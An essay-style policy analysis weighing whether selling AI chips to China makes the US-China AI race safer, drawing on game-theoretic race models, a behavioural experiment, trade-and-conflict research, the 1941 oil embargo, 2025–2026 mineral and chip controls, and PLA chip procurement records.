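Refusing to sell chips can delay a rival, but the delay makes AI safer only if the country in front spends the time on tests and safeguards. The delay may also make AI more dangerous if the country behind takes bigger risks to catch up. Direct evidence on either point is scarce, so researchers have mostly relied on mathematical models.

### Caution in front, gambling behind

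In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and other heads of American AI companies soon supported him. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe the main obstacle. Each company may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. They list Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, among those who have made versions of this argument. A wide lead weakens the argument, since a developer that is a year ahead can stop for six months and still be in front. The safety case for keeping chips from China is that it would help American developers keep such a lead.

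The opposite worry is that the country behind will take more risks. Rendall and colleagues think that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were lagging behind a rival. They add that regulation can sometimes stop companies within a country from cutting safety to compete, but that it is much harder to stop countries from doing the same. If they are right, refusing to sell chips could make the follower more reckless even if it makes the leader more careful.

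### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the disaster ruins every team.

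A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad it is to lose. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore holds back as long as:

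(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without losing first place, so:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and *d*/*e*

chance of disaster = 1 − leader's safety

Armstrong and colleagues published this result. If *d* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2 to win, and winning that way is worth no more to it than losing. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could win with a safety of almost 0.3. That is better than the 0.25 it gets by losing, so it would lower its safety and overtake.

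Now suppose that the leader's country sells chips to the follower's and that this halves the lead.

| Effect of the sale | Lead (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Halves the lead only | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Halves the lead and enmity | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Halves the lead and cuts enmity by three-quarters | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 20% |

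The sale makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to reduce enmity, but they do not work out what happens when sharing also narrows the lead.

A sale does no harm, however, as long as the lead stays at or above enmity (*e*), because the leader then takes every precaution. With a lead of 0.8 and enmity of 0.4, for example, the supplier could give up half its lead with no loss of safety. Widening a lead that large would not improve safety either.

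The model measures the lead in units of safety, so converting it into months requires knowing how much time a developer saves by skipping precautions. If skipping all of them saved ten months, a two-month lead would equal 0.2. If it saved only two months, any longer lead would be enough for full safety. Nobody has a good estimate of the time saved, but the rule about proportions doesn't require one if each month of lead counts equally. By the earlier estimates, three million H200s would take a little over three months off a lag of about seven, so enmity would have to fall by nearly half to compensate. The licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October took off at most four days, or less than 2% of the lag, so a very slight improvement in relations would offset them.

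Only the follower's enmity matters in the derivation, because the follower decides whether to cut corners to overtake. For chip sales, the relevant enmity is how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. A sale that reassured Washington but didn't change Beijing's view would not help.

What matters is also the lead over whichever team is closest to overtaking, which may be another American company. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation also works if enmity differs. Each competitor then limits the leader's safety to *d*/*e*, and the leader has to keep to the lowest limit. Suppose an American competitor trails by 0.05 with an enmity of 0.2, giving a limit of 0.25, and a Chinese developer trails by 0.2 with an enmity of 0.5, giving a limit of 0.4. The leader's safety is 0.25, and a wider lead over China would not raise it. Halving the lead over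 China would lower the Chinese limit to 0.2 and raise the chance of disaster from 75% to 80%, a much smaller increase than in the two-team case.

A supplier might also reduce enmity without giving up any of its lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give part of its prize to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the teams consider those donations 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster drops from 60% to 36%. The pledge is hard to trust because the winner might become powerful enough to break it. Chips have the advantage that the rival receives them before the race is over.

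### How much caution a lead can buy

Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, so their model cannot show a leader pausing while the follower catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, gives a formula for how long such a pause can last:

time to catch up = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

*G* is the lead, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* is the rate at which the leader's knowledge spreads to the follower. Suppose the follower would need eight months to close the gap by its own research alone, and *δ* is 5% a month. With the help of the leader's knowledge, the follower catches up in 6.7 months. If extra chips make its research 25% faster, it catches up in 5.6 months.

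In the full scenario of Gan's paper, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the time the follower needs to catch up and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 4.8 percentage points. Halving that growth is a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, so the results suggest that restrictions have a modest benefit, though the scenario is hypothetical. Gan also finds that rules slowing only the leader's own developers can raise global risk by letting the follower catch up.

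*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario to illustrate how much a few months matter. The scenario covers the period between an AI that can automate programming for AI research and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judges that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. If developers halve the share of computing power they devote to making AI more capable, the period lasts about 22 months.

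American developers with a four-month lead over China could therefore halve that share without falling behind, provided they all did it. Gan's value for a month of delay implies that this would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 65% at best, before counting any risk from Chinese developers. A rule binding all three companies in the scenario would extend the period to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. On these numbers, an agreement would reduce the risk much more than a lead of a few months would.

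A leader also has to want to give up some of its lead for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it always does, because it gains nothing from being further ahead than it needs to be. Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that a company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its competitor's AI improves. In their model, two companies each choose how fast to advance their AI while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the better AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible, and a larger gap between that AI and safety research can make it more likely.

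When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing at every stage is no longer a stable outcome. In between, they may either race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other. In one example, a leader can slow to the pace of safety research and let the follower catch up. If the follower then slows down too, the leader earns more than it would have by racing. If the follower keeps racing, the leader earns slightly less than it would have by racing from the start (0.340 instead of 0.345 per unit of initial profit), so a leader that expects this does not slow down.

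Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a lead alone does not make a government cautious. A government that thinks the risk is low will keep going however far ahead it is, and one that fears the risk still has to consider what the rival will do after catching up.

### When the follower can gamble

In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team case, the follower never wins, so its recklessness matters only because it puts pressure on the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) considers a follower that may deploy a dangerous technology itself. Two states learn about the technology over time, and each can deploy it now or wait to understand it better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but also raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both states alike.

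The risk depends on how far behind the follower is and on its enmity, meaning how much it hates losing to the leader. A follower with almost no chance of winning does not gamble. A follower that is behind but still capable can win only by cutting corners, and it does so if enmity is high. If that follower draws level, it has less need to gamble, and the risk to both states falls. But if enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, catching up raises the risk.

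This gives advocates of sales an argument they could not draw from the simpler model, because helping a hostile and capable rival catch up could make everyone safer. China probably counts as capable, since its models are only months behind. But even three million H200s would leave the United States with several times as much computing power as China, so the sales under discussion would not make the two countries equal. A sale that moves a rival from hopelessly behind to slightly behind gives it a new reason to take risks.

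In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too wide nor too narrow. Unlike an ordinary chip sale, the bargain makes the follower's access depend on its restraint.

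Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states hold back from the most powerful version of the technology when each use of it carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, both use it as soon as they can. Safety research that lowered the risk per use from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk of disaster. But larger improvements make the race safer, so a leader that uses its lead for safety work needs enough time to make them.

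The first atomic test is a partial example of risk-taking under competition. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were wrong, but Stafford and colleagues recount that some worry persisted until the test in July 1945. They attribute the decision to go ahead with the bomb partly to fear that Germany would build one. Yet Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so this fear cannot explain why the Americans still took the risk.

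### What the two sides know about each other

Information about the rival can change how careful each side is, even if the lead stays the same. Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the chance of disaster, which I apply here to two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The chance is 50% if neither team knows anything about capabilities, including its own, 78% if each knows only its own, and 67% if each knows both teams' capabilities. The risk is lowest when neither team knows anything because a team that cannot tell whether the race is close has less reason to cut corners.

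Real developers know at least roughly how capable they are, so the useful comparison is between the last two situations. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, finds that open information is usually safer than private information. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. The first effect is normally stronger, except in races where even a small advantage almost guarantees victory. The paper also notes that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. Exaggerated claims about a secret Chinese programme, like the one Sam Altman made to American officials in 2017, could have that effect.

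Secrecy also makes mutual restraint harder to maintain. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between the moment a company improves its AI and the moment its competitor finds out. The longer the delay, the further ahead a company can get by secretly breaking an understanding to hold back before its competitor reacts. At moderate levels of risk, restraint collapses once the delay passes a certain length.

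Chip sales could give Washington slightly better information about China's computing power if licensed chips replaced smuggled ones. Officials can count licensed chips, whereas estimates of the number of smuggled chips differ by more than a factor of five. Washington would not learn more about what Chinese developers do with that computing power.

### More competitors and more expensive chips

Selling chips can also turn a distant follower into a serious competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with open information and the same values as before, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%, because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. According to Gan, a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn shows that splitting a fixed amount of resources among more developers makes them devote a larger share to speed. Scarce chips are such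 a resource, so selling some to China could have this effect even if the world's total computing power stayed the same.

The price of computing power matters too, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager studied it in 2023 together with subsidies for safety. An export ban makes advanced chips more expensive for the rival, which also needs them for safety research. A developer in Gan's scenario uses 50% of its computing power for capability, 5% for safety and the rest for customers. If it had to cut back while behind, it might well cut the safety work first. Cheaper chips would not guarantee more safety work, though, because a developer in a hurry could use all the extra computing power to move faster.

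One of Gan's results seems to contradict the claim that a narrow lead is dangerous. If every company published its findings immediately, no company could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lead of zero makes disaster certain. The results differ because Armstrong's teams can still win from a tie by dropping precautions, while Gan's companies gain no advantage by hurrying. Chip sales resemble Armstrong's model more closely, because they narrow the gap but leave each side free to pull ahead. Gan adds that real companies publish late and keep some research private.

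### Testing the idea on people

All these results depend on assumptions about how developers behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed people in a simple race. They recruited volunteers online and paired them as competing companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, but could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

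The game is based on models such as the one in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022). When unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and the prize is near, those models predict that a chance of disaster between about 33% and 78% will lead competition to favour unsafe development, even though everyone would be better off with safe development. Outside that range, competition leads to whichever is better for the group.

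Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported none of them. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. Players behaved differently in the 10% condition, which the researchers added later, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference.

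The findings about leads come from exploratory analysis, which researchers carry out after seeing the data, so they are more likely to reflect chance patterns. The analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. In the fullest model, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter.

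That result is fragile, and the paper's title overstates it. It applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048, against a threshold of 0.05). When the researchers left out each player's first choice, it was no longer significant (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite, with slightly more Unsafe choices at larger leads.

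The evidence that players react to each other is stronger. The odds that a player would switch from Safe to Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Even this may not be cause and effect, because both players' choices depended on what had happened earlier in the race. But it suggests that seeing a rival take risks may matter more than the size of the gap.

The rules also gave players who were behind little to lose by gambling. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who repeated the game with AI language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*, point out that only the winner or tied winners could suffer a setback. A player who chose Unsafe and still lost kept all the points from earlier rounds. In the race that governments fear, a disaster would also hurt the loser, which should make a follower more careful than the players were. The language models cannot stand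 in for human players, because their strategies were very different from one another and some tracked the state of the game poorly.

A laboratory game can show that ordinary people respond to a competitor's behaviour under certain incentives, but not how strongly a government would respond. Volunteers play alone for small sums and finish within minutes, while governments have advisers and rival ministries, can negotiate, and often don't know who is ahead. Officials may be more cautious than volunteers because so much is at stake, or less cautious because they fear defeat more than a player fears losing a few points.

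An experiment closer to the question of chip sales would give the trailing player a few extra steps halfway through the race, and both players would lose everything in any disaster. Researchers could then compare both players' choices with those in races without the extra steps. If the trailing player became more careful and the leader did not become less careful, the result would be the first behavioural evidence that access to chips can make a race safer.

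## Judging whether trade and dependence restrain a rival

A chip sale that narrows the seller's lead can still make the race safer if it reduces the rival's hostility enough. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether trade makes rivals less hostile, or at least more careful. Most study war and trade in general, so their findings apply only indirectly to AI chips.

### Five accounts of trade and conflict

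In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), the political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal argue that trade restrains governments because a conflict would cut off business that both countries value. They measure each country's dependence as the trade between the two divided by that country's GDP. They then use the lower figure, because the less dependent country is freer to use force.

Licensed chip sales are very small by this measure. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from them in the quarter to 25 October 2026, or about $10 billion a year, which is roughly 0.03% of American GDP. Even three million H200s at $27,000 each would be worth $81 billion, or less than 0.3%. But these percentages understate how much losing the chips would hurt China, because no other country sells anything as good.

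In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman separated two effects of trade on power. Through the "supply effect", imports of important goods make the buyer stronger. Through the "influence effect", the supplier gains power over the buyer because it can threaten to stop selling. This influence is greatest when the buyer would lose a lot and could not easily find another supplier, while the supplier would lose little. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany, which took more than half of Bulgaria's exports by 1938, although Bulgaria accounted for only a tiny part of German trade. He also noticed that people who profit from such trade press their own government to stay on good terms with the partner. Chinese internet companies that want H200s are in that position, but so far they have not persuaded Beijing.

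A chip sale strengthens the rival as soon as the chips are running, but gives the supplier influence only if the rival comes to need more of them. The quarter's licensed sales added so little to China's computing power that China would have little reason to fear a threat to withhold the same amount in future.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, extends Hirschman's idea to networks. For instance, banks around the world send payment instructions through SWIFT, a company in Belgium. A state with legal authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off, as happened to Iranian banks in 2012. American export law gives Washington similar authority over foreign chip factories that use American tools. According to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, which cites the Financial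 Times, the two companies paused some deliveries after the rule of November 2026 while they applied for licences. The pause affected even chips for smartphones. Farrell and Newman expect states under such pressure to look for ways around the hub.

In *Allies, Adversaries, and International Trade* (1994), Joanne Gowa argues that trade lets a country use its resources more efficiently and so frees some of them for its armed forces. A state therefore becomes safer by trading with an ally but can become less safe by trading with an adversary. Advocates of chip sales hope that imports will persuade Beijing to spend less on its own chip factories, but Gowa's argument implies that Beijing could spend the savings on missiles. The supplier also gains from trade, though it has so far gained very little from licensed chip sales to China.

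Dale Copeland thinks that a state's expectations of future trade matter more for peace than the present level of trade. According to a roundtable on his 2015 book *Economic Interdependence and War* by the diplomatic history forum H-Diplo/ISSF, he tries to reconcile the liberal and realist schools. Liberals expect trade to bring peace by making war costly. Realists, as summarised in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder, 2015), regard dependence as a vulnerability that a state may try to escape by seizing what it needs. Copeland argues that a dependent state stays peaceful while it expects trade to continue and becomes dangerous when it expects to lose it.

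A simple inequality captures the buyer's side of this. Suppose trade is worth *B* to the buyer if it continues, a cut-off would cost it *C*, and it thinks the chance of trade continuing is *p*. Dependence is worth the risk only if:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which simplifies to *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If a Chinese cloud company would gain $1 billion from American chips but lose $3 billion if Washington cut it off after it had built its software around them, buying them is worthwhile only if the company is more than 75% sure that the supply will continue. The threat to withhold chips gives the supplier its influence, but each use of the threat makes the buyer less sure of its supply.

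Another political scientist, Erik Gartzke, objects that Copeland's emphasis on future trade adds little to the older argument about costs. In his view, a state makes the same calculation whether it expects to lose trade it already has or trade that has yet to begin. If he is right, Copeland's theory is less original than it looks, but what it implies for chip sales doesn't change.

### Why a supplier's promise is hard to believe

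Copeland's account leaves open why a buyer would expect a cut-off. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, attribute this fear to unequal power. A dominant state cannot commit to leaving a weaker state's economy alone, especially if it fears that the weaker state will turn growth into military strength. The weaker state knows that the dominant state may take part of the return on its investments through tariffs, sanctions or worse terms, so it invests less than it otherwise would.

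In their model, the weaker state expects to keep a share *p* of what it produces, where *p* is its chance of winning a war, because that is the most it can credibly demand. It therefore stops investing when its share of the return on the next dollar only just covers that dollar's cost. If output rises with the square root of investment and *p* is one half, the state invests a quarter of the efficient amount, and the two countries' combined net gain falls by 25%, for example from 100 to 75. In the two-period version, if neither country discounts the future, peace breaks down when war would cost the two countries less in total than the 25 they lose from underinvestment.

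The model implies, unusually, that a weaker state may choose war even while it is rising. A war between two nuclear powers would do far more harm than a chip embargo plausibly could, so the model gives little reason to expect that the controls alone would lead to one. The model better explains China's investment choices. Washington can later devalue a Chinese company's data centre if it is built around American chips, but not if it is built around Huawei's.

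Monteiro and Debs think that institutions such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) can reduce the danger by giving a powerful state more to lose if it singles out one country. The WTO offers China little protection against chip controls. China complained to it about the original controls in December 2022, but trade rules contain an exception for national security, and the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019.

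One objection to the claim that trade makes war too costly is that a state may demand more when trade makes its opponent reluctant to fight. The overall effect on the risk of war is therefore uncertain. In the same way, if China depended on American chips, it might act more cautiously, but the United States might then demand more of it.

### Statistics on trade and war

Russett and Oneal studied military disputes, including threats and shows of force as well as fighting, between pairs of countries from the 1880s to 1992. They accounted for distance, alliances, relative power and type of government. Pairs whose mutual dependence was one standard deviation higher, a large difference in this data, were roughly 40% less likely to have a dispute in any given year.

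Katherine Barbieri found nearly the opposite in a 1996 study of the years from 1870 to 1938, in which pairs of countries with close trade ties had more disputes. The studies disagree partly because they measured dependence differently. Barbieri measured trade with each partner as a share of a country's total trade, while Russett and Oneal measured it as a share of GDP. A country that trades little overall but does most of it with one neighbour is therefore highly dependent by her measure and only slightly dependent by theirs.

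The harder problem is separating cause from effect, because companies avoid trading with countries they expect their own country to fight. Peace could therefore increase trade even if trade did nothing to prevent conflict. In 2004 Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny estimated both effects together and found that disputes reduced trade, but found no evidence that trade reduced disputes. Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 that this analysis had not properly accounted for the size of countries and the distance between them. When they corrected for both, trade again appeared to reduce conflict.

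In 2008, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but that trade with the rest of the world made it more likely, since a country with many partners loses less if trade with one of them ends. China is the largest trading partner of many countries, which would reduce the harm it suffers from a break with the United States.

Trade in general probably restrains rivals somewhat on average, but the average is a poor guide to the United States and China. Pairs of rival great powers are rare in the data, and Britain and Germany traded heavily until they went to war in 1914. The studies also count all goods equally per dollar, including soybeans and advanced processors, although only the processors add directly to the buyer's AI capability.

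### The oil embargo of 1941

Critics of export controls most often cite the American oil embargo on Japan. In 1941 Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, and it had been at war in China since 1937. Japan had reason to expect trouble well before the embargo. Washington gave notice in July 1939 that it would end the two countries' commercial treaty, restricted aviation fuel exports in July 1940, and banned scrap iron exports that autumn. Japan responded by stockpiling oil.

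On 2 July 1941, Japan's leaders approved an advance into southern Indochina and accepted that it might lead to war with Britain and the United States. Washington froze Japanese assets on 26 July, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies imposed similar restrictions. President Roosevelt may have meant to let some oil through, but officials never released the money to pay for it, and by August shipments had stopped. Japan had enough oil for perhaps 18 months to two years of war. In September its leaders decided to prepare for war if talks failed by early October. In October the head of its naval staff complained that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

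On one reading, the embargo caused the attack because it set a deadline. Fuel reserves shrank with every month of negotiation, so leaders who thought war was likely preferred to fight while they still could. Monteiro and Debs cite Scott Sagan for the general idea that a weak state may fight because it expects its position to get worse.

Other historians think the embargo mainly affected the timing of the war. Japan had accepted the risk of war before Washington froze its assets, and Admiral Yamamoto had proposed an attack on Pearl Harbor in January. Japan could also have tried to regain its oil supply by withdrawing from China, but its army refused. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) starts earlier, with officers who concluded from Germany's defeat in the First World War that Japan must become self-sufficient. Their attempts to seize the resources Japan lacked made the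 country even more dependent on American oil and steel.

The second reading seems better supported on why the two countries were in conflict, and the first on why war came in December 1941. A contingency plan from January does not show that Japan would have attacked that year if it had had enough oil. The lesson for chips also depends on the assumed alternative to the embargo. Continued oil sales would have removed the deadline, but they would also have fuelled the Japanese navy and the war in China, as Gowa's argument predicts.

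A chip embargo gives a country's leaders much less reason than an oil embargo does to think they must act within months. Chips keep working after the supplier stops selling them, whereas oil gets used up, so the country keeps the computing power it has and falls behind only as better chips are made elsewhere. Japan could also hope to replace its lost oil by capturing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, but Taiwan's chip factories would be very hard to capture in working order.

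### Where the leverage over chips lies

The durability of chips also weakens the supplier's threats. Washington cannot shut down an H200 that is already running in a Chinese data centre, though it can withhold the next shipment, new software and repairs.

Withholding software gives a seller limited leverage, because a company can keep using the versions of CUDA it has installed and would lack only later improvements and support for newer chips. Withholding repairs matters more, because large systems break down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faults in chips or their memory interrupted Meta's training 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. If each fault had permanently disabled a chip, a data centre would lose about 9% of its chips a year and still have three-quarters of them after three years. The real loss would be smaller, since engineers can often clear a fault by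 restarting the machine. A rival denied repairs would therefore lose capacity slowly and have time to find spare parts on the black market.

Future supply is the strongest of these levers, but it works only if the buyer knows what behaviour the supplier wants and expects to receive more chips in return. Advocates of sales say that dependence would restrain Beijing, but they seldom say which actions by Beijing would end the sales.

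The supplier has the most control over rented chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the November rule, a foreign data centre may need American permission for chips it already has if it starts renting them to Chinese companies on a large scale. The rule also applies when a data centre uses the chips to train models for such companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that, before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected rented chips to provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Washington could in principle have kept the restriction as a threat. By imposing it, the government gained the delay described earlier but gave up part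 of its influence over what Beijing does next.

### China's rare-earth controls in 2025

China's restrictions on mineral exports test whether dependence restrains a rival with the roles reversed, because here the United States depends on China. China produced 99% of the world's low-purity gallium in 2025, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to American government estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Chipmakers and arms manufacturers need several of these materials. In December 2024 Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider American chip controls.

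China took a more painful measure in April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs on most of the world. It began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and many other machines. Ganglani (2026) recounts in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe. Washington stopped sales of chip-design software to China in May, then lifted the ban in July under a deal that also restored some rare-earth shipments.

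The quarrel resumed in the autumn. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and on 9 October China greatly widened its rare-earth controls. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed to a truce. The United States lowered tariffs and suspended the ownership rule for a year. The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US* (2025) reported that China suspended its October controls, and its ban on exporting those three metals to the United States until 27 November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) pointed out that exporters still needed licences, so Beijing could slow shipments again without announcing a new ban.

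Dependence on imported minerals did restrain Washington for a while, which made concessions on tariffs and two technology controls. The threat to cut off supplies worked quickly because factories use up minerals, as Japan's navy used up oil, and many factories had only small stocks. Chips aren't used up in this way, so a chip supplier can't expect equally fast results.

The effect did not last, however. The United States tried to end its dependence on Chinese minerals, much as China had tried to end its dependence on American chips. It urged other countries to buy minerals outside China and began funding new mines and refineries, though Tom's Hardware expected meaningful output to take years. In November 2026, with the truce still in force, the Commerce Department imposed its rule on overseas data centres.

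### The reaction to the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies began to prepare for a cut-off before Washington announced one. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report published on 12 November, four days before the rule, found that some had contacted foreign data centres about reserving capacity because a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had made tighter controls look likely. Traders in China's grey market were stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips for the same reason. The report relies on three unnamed people, but their account fits Copeland's theory that a buyer that expects to lose its supply hurries to secure what it can.

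Other customers soon wanted the capacity that Chinese companies were losing. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that Asian data centres looked for American buyers, and that the price of renting a B300 fell by 7% from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. The price had already begun to fall in October, so the rule explains only part of the drop. It was still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier. If demand stays this strong, cutting off Chinese customers costs the industry little, which makes further American restrictions more credible.

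Beijing responded to the rule with harsh words but much milder action on minerals. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November Beijing extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports until 27 January 2027, while keeping its separate ban on exports to American military users. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), noted that the extension is "only for two months" and that the new date roughly matches the end of the trade truce on 10 January.

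Analysts quoted by NDTV offered reasons for this restraint. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that new controls on rare earths would destroy the truce and that Trump was Beijing's best hope of stopping further chip restrictions. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected more pressure once the new Congress met in January, because Democrats wanted stricter chip controls. On this view, Beijing held back to protect a relationship it expected to become harder. It may also have wanted to save its strongest measure for the January talks. A two-month extension fits either motive.

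The restraint had limits. On 30 November China announced export controls on certain advanced robots, to take effect on 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes them as a response to American restrictions on foreign robots from July, so they are weak evidence of retaliation over chips. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, sees them as part of a systematic effort to control technologies in which Chinese companies are strong. Restrictions on some AI and biotechnology exports may follow soon, according to CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge*. Washington also escalated, announcing plans in the last week of November for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. It threatened to double the rate if talks collapsed, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning,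 says curbs hurt firms*.

Beijing held back in late November, but the supply of American AI chips can hardly have been the reason. Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments a week before China renewed the suspension, and the new rule was closing off rented capacity. The prospect of future sales may have played some part, because Trump had just helped Jensen Huang regain his post as Nvidia's chief executive. China had more at stake in the rest of its trade with the United States, which Washington can keep open while refusing to sell chips.

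## Checking the military use of the chips and the danger in a crisis

If supplying chips does little to restrain Beijing, a supplier has to consider both what China's armed forces could do with the chips and the danger that refusing to sell them could make a crisis over Taiwan or AI more likely.

### What military buyers ask for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their equipment requests so that companies can bid. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for the business-intelligence company WireScreen. According to The Wire China, PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. The A100, which Washington restricted in October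 2022, appears in 177 records, and the newer H100 appears in 58. WireScreen also found failed tenders and a shortage of suppliers, so the controls made the chips harder to buy but did not stop the PLA from buying them.

McFaul and Bresnick describe similar requests for chips and for Chinese AI models in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* summarises a Business Insider review that found more.

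| Date | Request | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A cyber training range that works with DeepSeek's models | Practising "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | 16 H100s | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics | McFaul and Bresnick |
| July 2025 | A server with H20s | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" | McFaul and Bresnick |
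| August 2025 | A system built on a DeepSeek model | Translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
| 2025 | At least eight H20s, in three separate requests | Running DeepSeek-R1 | Neowin |

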